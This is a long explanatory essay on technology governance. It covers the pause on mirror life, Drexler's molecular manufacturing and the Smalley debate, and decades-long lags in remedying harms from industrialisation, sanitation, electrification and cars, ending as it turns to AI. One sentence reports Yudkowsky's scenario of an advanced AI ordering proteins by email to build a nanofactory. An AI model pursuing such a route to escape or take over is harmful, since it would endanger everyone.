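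Several scientists once hoped to make mirror cells, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. In 2019 the National Science Foundation granted $3 million for this work, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, who co-led that project, was the lead author of a December 2024 article in *Science* that warned against creating mirror life and was accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The group feared that natural predators and immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. They thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make such an organism.

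Nobody knows whether the warning about mirror bacteria is right. Asimov Press notes that words such as "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Biological risk from the mirror world* thought ordinary bacteria would probably outcompete mirror ones, which would struggle to find food they could use. Some of these questions cannot be settled without creating the organism, and if the warning is correct, that experiment could be irreversible.

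Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject adaptation as a defence because they expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists, and afterwards it may be too late to prevent the harm. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, since the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to help.

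Scientists have voluntarily stopped most work on creating mirror bacteria. Adamala and other researchers wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all such work had halted. After the Asilomar meeting of February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies reportedly refuse to fund research that leads to a mirror microbe.

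Governments and international bodies have moved more slowly. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers proposed a global forum to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Neither body can make binding rules. The firmest step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. An institution that fails to report prohibited research may lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

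The American policy has the same gap as the NIH guidelines of 1976, because it binds only institutions that receive federal funding. Others are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban on dangerous research would need a new law. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

The pause on mirror life has been easy to keep so far. *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a column in Mint, attributes this to five conditions. Researchers agreed about the danger, no commercial money had come in, few people did the work, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own project. The columnist thinks the pause needed all five, but one case cannot show that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that mirror bacteria appear to offer little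 benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners an obvious advantage.

The agreement matters despite weak demand for the organism, because Adamala and others gave up work they had wanted to do. They had a strong professional interest in finding the danger exaggerated, which makes their warning more credible. But their goal was distant, and no company or army has yet asked for the organism. Kalra and colleagues warn that someone might still pursue it, either because they dismiss the danger or because they believe they could control the organism as a weapon.

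Researchers also disagree about where prevention should begin. Much of the work that could bring mirror life closer has other uses, including improving medicines and building ordinary synthetic cells. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living parts to build a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was an ordinary one, but similar methods might one day help someone build a mirror cell. Some scientists would forbid making a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Others would let such work continue under closer scrutiny because a mirror ribosome could also make useful drugs.

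## Molecular manufacturing: preparing for a revolution that did not come

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that people might one day build tiny machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Over the next twenty years his supporters founded an institute and wrote safety guidelines, and Congress ordered a scientific review. Nobody has yet built such a machine, and most of what governments regulate as nanotechnology is fine particles.

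### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid, where molecules collide at random. They control the result by choosing ingredients that react only in the way they want. Drexler proposed controlling where the molecules meet. In his method, called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm or conveyor would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on an unfinished part and hold it there until a bond formed. The molecule would touch nothing else on the way, so it would have little chance to react in the wrong place.

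Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book, presented protein engineering as the first major step towards molecular assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, points out that Drexler never claimed assemblers could build everything that could exist.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts, until the product was large enough to use. He expected each of the smallest devices to perform about a million operations a second. They would be this fast because they were so small. A part that moves at the same speed as one in an ordinary machine, but travels a millionth of the distance, finishes in a millionth of the time.

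An assembler that could build most things could presumably build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines (2³⁶), and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of materials first. He feared that escaped replicators might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which became known as the grey goo problem. Bacteria also multiply exponentially, and a few can double even faster, but lack of food and competition from other organisms stop them long before they outweigh the Earth. Drexler's fear therefore depended on artificial replicators being much hardier than living ones.

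### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he said that Drexler's robots would never exist. The way an atom bonds depends on all the atoms around it, so he argued that a machine would need a separate arm to control each of them. Because the arms would themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. Atoms would also stick to the arms and not come off. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

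*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the four letters in which the two men debated the question. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed machines with a finger for every atom. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would hold one another in place. Enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already do precise chemistry without such fingers.

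Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He argued that Drexler's machines either needed water, and could build little beyond the materials of living things, or relied on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, he said, and his machines would add control over where the molecules met. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

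Experiments have since undermined Smalley's broadest claim. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force and no water. The next year Drexler wrote, in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), that he had found no scientist willing to defend the argument about water. But the Osaka experiment moved one atom at a time on a carefully prepared surface, and a factory would need many different reactions that almost never fail. Nobody has shown that such reactions exist, so Smalley's point about the short list still stands.

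### Guidelines, a law and a change of wording

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for advanced technologies. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, that led to safety guidelines. The June 2000 version said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Unlike the molecular biologists who in 1974 paused experiments they could already do, the Monterey group had no work to pause, so the fact that nobody has broken their rule does not show that it worked.

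Drexler later played down the danger of an accident. He told Smalley that his factories would not involve roaming swarms of replicators. A machine that stays on a desk and depends on supplied chemicals cannot spread through a forest, but it could still make more factories, which could produce weapons in huge numbers. Drexler wanted the United States and its allies to develop the technology first, and wrote that failing to do so would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

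The American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across its agencies. Bill Joy's essay appeared the same year, and a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2003 credited it with energising the debate. In May a House committee approved a version of the bill *HR 766* that ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the study was to estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda.

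The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), took effect on 3 December, two days after the exchange of letters appeared. It called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form a structure without machines to position them. Chemists could already do this. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Mark Modzelewski, the group's president, doubted that the new study would examine Drexler's ideas. Foresight Institute quoted him as saying, "Frankly, we already know what the bill asks for is possible".

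The act did keep a separate study of responsible development, which was to cover self-replicating machines. It also authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over the four years from 2005, rising from $810 million in the first year to just over $1 billion in the last. Smalley had feared that talk of danger would threaten support for the field, but Congress still planned to spend more on it.

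### The review of 2006

The change of wording mattered less than Drexler's supporters feared, because the reviewers examined the broader question anyway. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, but that errors would limit it. If each join has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with a million joins comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joins about 0.005% of the time. Any process for making complex products therefore has to prevent, remove or tolerate errors, as living cells and ordinary factories do.

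Drexler meant his designs to keep errors extremely rare. The reviewers accepted that his calculations used established science, but found it hard to judge them because so few of the key ideas had been tested in experiments. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The reviewers compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to plans for an elevator into space, which nobody has built.

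They concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, or the best way to develop them. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the long-term goal, but set no budget or deadline. The Foresight Institute welcomed their report as better than earlier ones from Washington. The advice was sensible, since more argument without experiments would probably have repeated the letters of 2003.

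### Particles instead of replicators

Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, used the word nanotechnology in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler popularized it in the 1980s as a name for assemblers. As public money arrived, chemists and materials scientists applied the word to their work on very small structures, and by 2003 Drexler was using "molecular manufacturing" to keep his goal distinct. The New Atlantis argued that politicians were paying for his vision while companies were selling products such as stain-resistant trousers.

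| | Molecular manufacturing as people imagined it | Nanomaterials as companies sold them |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Almost any object, including more factories | Sunscreens, coatings, fabrics and parts of electronic devices |
| Main fears | Runaway copying and mass-produced weapons | Damage to lungs and pollution |
| People at risk first | Potentially everyone | Workers who breathe in particles |
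| Response | Design rules and calls for a moratorium | Toxicity tests and registration |

The 2006 review's discussion of responsible development focused on health and the environment. In two studies, researchers had put carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) into the lungs of mice and rats and found harmful effects unlike those of ordinary soot-like particles. There were few papers on the toxicity of such engineered materials, about one for every 100 on other ultrafine particles. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on health and environmental research in 2006, while the campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year.

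Existing laws fitted these materials badly. American law required regulators to decide whether a substance was new, but a particle can have the same composition as a familiar chemical and behave differently because of its size. The National Research Council noted that the Food and Drug Administration might not know that a product contained nanomaterials unless its maker said so.

Regulators adapted over the next fifteen years. The United States introduced a one-time reporting rule for many nanoscale materials in 2017, and the European Union has required specific safety information on them since 2020. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring, partly because scientists could not rule out that its particles, some of them nanoscale, damage DNA. Even the Foresight Institute, whose guidelines had begun as rules for replicators, added the toxicity of small particles to them in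 *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006).

### Where the technology stands

Microscope tips can now place single atoms in useful devices. The 2006 review described Australian scientists who had put individual phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. In December 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of that work, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms in silicon. This is atomically precise fabrication, but it is slow, and conventional methods produce most of the device. The process does not make objects in bulk, and the equipment does not copy itself.

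Chipmaking has also fallen behind the pace that might have brought it to the scale of atoms. The 2006 reviewers calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, factories would work at that scale in about forty years. At that rate, features would have shrunk from 90 nanometres to about 6 nanometres by 2026. The narrowest wires in chips now sold under the trade name "2-nanometre" are still roughly 10 nanometres wide or more.

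Drexler's first step, designing proteins, has gone much better. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory reported protein axles and rotors that assembled themselves, although random thermal motion moved them and no motor drove them in one direction. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory and its collaborators reported enzymes designed from scratch. Most of this research is meant to produce medicines, vaccines and catalysts. No one has used designed proteins to build the harder, more precisely controlled machines that Drexler wanted next.

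Some people still expect the original vision to be realized. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease. In 2024 he forecast nanoscale robots in the brain for the 2030s. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies is working on mechanosynthesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, suggested in 2022 that such an AI could order proteins by email and use them to build its first tiny factory. He assumes an AI could deduce much of what the 2006 reviewers thought only experiments could reveal. Few chemists or funding agencies treat molecular manufacturing as a near-term goal.

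### Why it did not arrive

Molecular manufacturing may have failed to arrive because it is technically difficult. Mechanosynthesis has worked for a handful of reactions, and Drexler said that a factory would require a long engineering programme in several stages. Another explanation is lack of money. The United States has put more than $40 billion into nanotechnology since 2001, but hardly any of it went to the kind of coordinated effort he requested. A British grant in 2008 funded one of the few direct tests, an attempt by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, to build diamond structures atom by atom. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms mechanically but built nothing in diamond. The two problems also reinforce each other, because agencies avoid projects that look impossible, and nobody then produces the results that might change their minds.

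Forty years without an assembler is therefore only weak evidence that one is impossible. Suppose someone in 1986 put the chance that assemblers were impossible at 50%. If a serious effort would have had a 2% chance of success each year, assuming assemblers were possible, forty years of failure should raise that estimate to about 69%. If the actual effort was so small that the yearly chance was only 0.2%, the estimate should rise only to 52%.

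The case is equally weak evidence about whether competition makes technologies inevitable. Drexler expected rivals to race to build assemblers. No such race occurred, but a determinist can answer that nobody yet knew how to build something that would give its owner an advantage. Work toward assemblers also offered few profitable products along the way, while ordinary nanomaterials could be sold immediately.

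It is not a success for restraint either. Joy wanted people to give up this research, and the writers Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). No government adopted one. Agencies declined to fund Drexler's programme mainly because they doubted it would work, and the industry group that lobbied against the study wanted to protect its products' reputation.

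The preparation consisted mostly of inexpensive workshops and reports, along with some public alarm, and it did not noticeably delay useful research. A ban on all nanoscale research in 2000 would have done far more harm. It could have held back the fatty nanoparticles that carry the genetic material in mRNA vaccines, which people received by the billion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

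## What unplanned adaptation cost in earlier revolutions

Farming, factory industry, electric power and the car arrived before laws, habits and institutions had adapted to them, and historians can partly measure what people went through in the meantime. There is no such record for molecular assemblers, because nobody has had to adjust to them.

### An argument from past transitions

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, accepts that technology has improved human life in the long run but argues that most people who lived through the largest changes were worse off for them. By its account, farming led to about ten thousand years of worse health, and industrialisation led to decades of dangerous work, pollution and disease. The essay allows for exceptions such as vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration, which directly help the people who use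 them, but argues that technologies that change how people produce things or organise themselves tend to benefit the powerful first.

The essay's evidence is weak. It started with farming and industry, then took more cases from ChatGPT's list of the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, metalworking, and a combined entry for electricity, computing and telecommunications. When asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, ChatGPT made one for all five. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that this question was leading and that a more neutral version had produced only benefits. Because the answer depended on the wording, the list is not evidence that harm is the usual pattern.

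Commenters disputed several cases. One doubted that iron belonged on the list, because people used so little metal for so long. The same commenter noted that large cities had been deadly since Roman times and that children had always worked. The commenter also thought electricity and telephones had helped the people they reached and had few side effects.

The essay also says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. Official returns for 1839 counted only about 420,000 workers in textile mills, the main kind of factory, in a population of more than 18 million. If industrialisation harmed a large part of the population, it must have done so mostly outside the factories, through prices, competition and crowded towns.

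### Farming

People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, beginning in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago. Evidence about their health comes mainly from skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood can make an adult shorter and leave grooves in tooth enamel, and some long infections scar bone. In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of studies from many regions. Most of the studies found more signs of poor health in early farmers than in the foragers before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people came to depend on maize around the twelfth century. Enamel defects then became about 50% more common, bone scars from infection roughly tripled, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

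Average height can also change because one population replaces another. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) allowed for this by comparing the skeletons of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. After this correction, the first farmers, in the Neolithic, were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier Europeans. Their descendants had regained about 2 centimetres by the Copper Age and 3.3 by the Iron Age. Farming reached south-eastern Europe around 6500 BC, and the Iron Age began there after about 1100 BC, so the recovery took roughly 5,000 years.

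Skeletal evidence can be misleading. A child who dies of a fever within days has no time to develop scars on the bones, while one who survives a long illness may carry them for life. A cemetery with more scarred bones may therefore hold people who were better at surviving disease. Birth rates also distort estimates of life expectancy. If farmers had more babies than foragers did, more of the skeletons would be small and the average age at death would fall, even if nobody's chances of survival had changed. Farming populations did grow faster, so the drop from 26 to 19 probably exaggerates the harm. Birth rates do not distort adult height in this way, and height still suggests that early farmers were less healthy.

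A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that averages are the wrong measure, because there were probably more well-off people in AD 1000 than there were people in total in 10,000 BC. The strength of this objection depends on how much one values additional lives, and the larger population did not improve the health of the farmers who grew up stunted.

No reform ended the harm. Each step towards farming may have made sense at the time, and once there were too many people to live by foraging, they could not go back. Part of the adjustment happened through natural selection. The ability to digest milk spread among European adults because people without it left fewer surviving children.

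### Wages in industrial Britain

The gains from British industry took a long time to reach workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which is what a worker's pay will buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, near its end.

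Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and owners of capital saved and invested part of these profits. Wages began to keep up with output only when there was enough capital to make full use of the new methods. On this account, the pause ended without any reform, through investment paid for by the high profits that workers resented.

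Other economists blame bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive by taxing imported grain until 1846. If they are right, Parliament could have shortened the pause by repealing the Corn Laws sooner. Allen considers these causes incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause was much milder. Applying Allen's method correctly, he puts the rise in output per worker at 39%. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same sixty years range from 12% to 46.5%, depending mainly on which pay and price records a historian trusts. Even the highest estimate is only about 0.6% a year.

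Crafts also distinguishes what wages could buy from what they cost employers. British factories exported cotton cloth at rapidly falling prices, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Wages could therefore rise relative to the prices of the goods workers made while buying little more of the goods they needed. When he measures wages against the prices of British output, he finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Allen estimates instead that labour's share fell to 44% by 1860.

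The population was also growing faster than ever. Crafts calculates that under the conditions of earlier centuries, such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, so even the pause may count as a success when compared with what would probably have happened without industry.

Average wages are a poor measure of how the workers replaced by machines fared. Britain had around 200,000 cotton handloom weavers in the early 1830s, and their weekly earnings had fallen by more than half since about 1805. In 1835 Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their pay. Most of the trade had disappeared by the middle of the century, as weavers died or left and their children found other work. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that workers hurt by the new machines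 could turn to the Old Poor Law, a system of local relief that Parliament had created around 1600 to help people through bad harvests. Parliament made relief much harsher in 1834, when many weavers still needed it.

### Deaths in the towns

Higher wages might not have compensated people for moving to a town like Liverpool, where nearly half of children died before the age of five in 1838–44. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) reports that about 236 of every 1,000 babies there died before their first birthday, and about 301 of every 1,000 one-year-olds died before they were five. Together these rates imply that about 47% died before five (1 − 0.764 × 0.699), compared with about 17% in a largely rural part of Devon. Liverpool's infant death rate is uncertain because parents did not register every birth.

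Cities had been even deadlier before the factories. In the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died within a year. Small market towns such as Banbury and Lowestoft lost 209 to 270 per 1,000 in the decades before 1750, about as many as Liverpool a century later. English life expectancy rose during the first decades of industrialisation, from about 1760 to 1820, partly because inoculation and then vaccination were bringing smallpox under control. It then hardly changed until the 1870s.

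Historians disagree about that half-century. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that life expectancy in the largest towns fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s because fast-growing industrial towns neglected housing, water and sewers. Davenport finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose in the 1830s in both farming districts and industrial towns, and stayed high until about 1870. She attributes much of the rise to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney contested her methods. Davenport (2021), *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, used their method and still found no sharp drop in urban life expectancy.

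Her evidence makes it hard to blame industry for the whole rise in child deaths, but it doesn't rule out that conditions in the towns contributed. Vickers and Ziebarth cite an estimate that coal smoke accounts for about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country. Because people kept moving to places with higher death rates, those rates had to fall a lot before the national average could improve.

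Records of British soldiers suggest that men born between 1825 and 1850 were shorter than those born just before them, which would fit a decline in living conditions. But the army relied on volunteers. If civilian jobs improved, taller and healthier men may have stopped enlisting, and recruits would have become shorter even if the population had not. Defenders of the evidence reply that similar declines appear in too many separate groups for this to explain them all.

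### Child labour and the Factory Acts

Children had long worked on farms and in cottages, but the mills put them to work for long hours around dangerous machines, often far from home. In 1800 British cotton mills employed some 20,000 apprentices, according to UK Parliament, and many were orphans under ten whom the Poor Law authorities had sent to the mills.

Parliament recognised the problem early and in 1802 passed an act to protect apprentices, promoted by Sir Robert Peel, a rich mill owner. The act relied on local magistrates to appoint unpaid visitors. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that by 1819 a House of Lords committee had found that few visitors ever reported and that mill owners were increasingly failing to register. Peel was one of the few who still registered. An act of 1831 limited the working day to 12 hours for everyone under 18 but provided no means of enforcement.

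The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under 13 to eight hours a day, and created the first paid inspectors. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* says that there were four inspectors for 4,000 mills and that owners widely evaded the law. With 1,000 mills each, an inspector who visited one every working day would have needed more than three years to see them all.

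Parliament then gradually closed the gaps. It required owners to fence off dangerous machinery in 1844, set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in 1847, and extended the rules to most large factories in other industries in 1867, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*. It was 1897 before workers injured on the job could claim compensation without proving their employer was at fault.

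Few children under nine still worked in mills by 1833, before inspections began, so the laws were not the only reason that their numbers fell. But the factory system made reform easier, because an inspector could visit a mill, while nobody could have inspected every cottage where children spun and wove for their parents.

### Sewers

Cholera reached Britain in 1831, and its first outbreak killed 6,536 people in London, according to History Revealed's *Who was Joseph Bazalgette?* In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that towns were less healthy than the countryside and called for drains and sewers paid for by local taxes. Parliament acted only after the start of another epidemic, which killed 53,000 people, according to Newcastle University's *Government intervention*.

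The Public Health Act of 1848 let towns set up boards to provide water and drainage, but the central board could not force them to. The Health Foundation's *Public Health Act 1848* describes opposition from business interests and from people who saw central control as a threat to liberty.

In London, an early attempt at sanitation made matters worse. During the 1840s officials diverted household waste from cesspits into sewers that emptied into the Thames, from which several companies took drinking water. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette spent years drawing up plans for a better system while Parliament and others argued, according to Heritage Calling (2019). In the hot June of 1858 the river smelled so foul that members of Parliament could hardly bear to work beside it and approved the money within weeks.

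London's new sewer system opened in 1865 and was completed in 1875, according to the Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer*. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, was concentrated in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet fully working. In 1858, most officials still wrongly believed that bad air caused cholera, but removing the source of the smell also removed sewage from the water.

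Other towns took longer. Parliament made sanitation compulsory in 1872 and 1875 and offered cheap loans, yet by 1885 only 64% of towns had borrowed to build sewers and 40% to supply water. Local taxpayers resisted the expense. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* examines the accounts of more than 800 towns and finds that those facing higher interest rates invested less. The Treasury, worried about the growing debts of local government, had raised the rates on its loans even as its own borrowing became cheaper. After 1890 the average rate that towns paid fell from 4.0% to 3.4%. Investment surged, and 80% of towns had borrowed for sewers by 1903.

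Many people probably died because of these delays. Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, attributes about 30% of the fall in deaths over those years to town investment, or up to 60% after trying to account for the possibility that death rates influenced how much towns spent. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, link spending on water to fewer deaths among infants and children before the mid-1880s, and spending on sewers to fewer deaths at all ages after 1880. The benefit of sewers depended on how much a town had invested in water.

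The LessWrong essay counts sanitation as a technology that helped people at once. This is broadly true of working sewers, but towns needed them so badly partly because industry had crowded people together. If sewers are counted as a separate technology, industrialization looks worse than the two do together. But counting only the final result leaves out the decades between the crowding and the sewers.

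### Electric power

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet made the economy more productive, and compared them with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and they did not drive half of it until the early 1920s.

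A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected every machine to the shafts. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine, and had to run all the shafts even when only a few machines were working. When they first switched to electricity, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

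The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a sound factory to do this, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Electricity was also becoming cheaper, so the delay was not only due to learning. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this history when they predict that AI will take decades to change the economy.

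Slow electrification did harm mainly by delaying the benefits, and farmers waited longest. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms did, because power companies saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. The federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935, much of it to farmer-owned cooperatives, and more than nine in ten farms had power by the mid-1950s.

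Electricity also killed people and started fires. Here the remedy came fairly quickly, because insurance companies were paying for the fire damage. They helped produce a national wiring code in 1897, 15 years after Edison's first stations opened.

### Cars

Cars killed about 24 Americans for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, the first year with a usable national figure. By 2024 the rate was about 1.2. The rate fell for most of the period between 1921 and 1972, but total deaths rose from about 13,000 to a peak of about 54,600 because Americans were driving some 23 times as far.

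Traffic deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by about 80% between 1921 and 1961, before the federal government set any general safety standards for cars. Cities put up traffic lights, states began to license drivers, engineers built better roads, and people learned how to behave around traffic. Unplanned adaptation seems to have succeeded by this measure, but death rates don't measure what pedestrians lost. Streets had been places to walk, trade and play. In the 1920s motor clubs and carmakers promoted the word "jaywalker" to shame people who crossed where they liked, and pedestrians gave up most of the road.

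Between 1961 and 1966 the rate rose again, from about 4.9 to 5.5. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and the next year Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. New cars soon had to have seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash instead of striking the driver's chest.

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but only about 14% of American drivers wore one in 1983. In 1984, New York became the first state to require their use, and others followed. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear seat belts. In Britain, use rose from about 40% to more than 90% almost as soon as a similar law took effect in 1983.

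The American road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle improvements, including seat belts, had cut the risk of death by 56% between 1960 and 2012. Actual deaths per mile fell by about 77%. By that estimate, vehicle improvements alone would have left 44% of the original risk, so other changes, such as safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care, must have roughly halved the rest to reach 23%. This split is rough because the agency counts belts as a vehicle improvement, although their effect depends on law and habit.

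The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Later research on belts and other devices found large benefits, but the long-term trend gives his doubt some support. The death rate per mile fell by about 4% a year in the forty years before 1961 and by a little over 3% a year in the half-century after 1966. The easiest improvements may have come first, in which case the standards kept the decline from slowing further.

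Britain now has about 0.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, less than half the American rate. Drivers in both countries use similar cars, so much of the difference probably comes from roads, speeds and traffic enforcement.

### How long the remedies took

For each harm, the table shows the number of years between a date when public or industry leaders had clearly recognised it and the first remedy with real force. It leaves out farming because nobody recorded the harm, and the handloom weavers because no remedy came.

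| Harm | Recognition | Remedy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork of children in British mills | First Factory Act, 1802 | Paid inspectors, 1833 | 31 years |
| Sewage in London | Chadwick's report, 1842 | New sewers opened, 1865 | 23 years |
| Sewage in other English and Welsh towns | Chadwick's report, 1842 | Compulsory sanitation, 1872 and 1875 | 30 to 33 years |
| American farms without electricity | Industry committee on farm power, 1923 | Over 90% of farms connected, mid-1950s | About 30 years |
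| American road deaths | First national safety conference, 1924 | Federal law on vehicle safety, 1966 | 42 years |

The lags depend on the choice of dates. London's is 34 years if counted from the first cholera outbreak in 1831, but only seven if counted from the stench of 1858. The lag for other towns is 61 years if counted until four fifths of them had invested in sewers. The lag for cars leaves out the traffic lights and licences that had already saved many lives. Still, any reasonable choice of dates gives a lag of decades for most of these harms.

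Most of the remedies were deliberate. When people cite these revolutions as proof that societies adapt without planning, part of the adaptation they describe was the work of Chadwick, Bazalgette and the factory reformers, who met years of resistance.

Ignorance explains only some of the delay. Parliament knew in 1802 that mill children needed protection, and London's sewers worked even though their supporters misunderstood cholera. More often, the people who would have to pay were not the ones suffering. Mill children could not vote, and before 1867 neither could most of their fathers. These children had no strong movement behind them until the 1830s, although Lindblom thought every important interest has a group watching over it. Wealth mattered too, as Wildavsky would have expected, since many towns built sewers only when they could borrow cheaply.

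The table also includes only harms that eventually had an effective remedy. In 1965 scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas could change the climate in harmful ways. Sixty-one years later, global emissions are still near their record high, so the lag for this consequence of the industrial revolution is already longer than any in the table.

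## How much time societies have to adapt to AI

Cities and parliaments took decades to deal with sewage, factory work and cars after people recognised the harm. AI systems now improve noticeably within months. Whether societies can adapt in time depends on how fast the systems improve, people start using them and institutions respond.

### Capability, adoption and law

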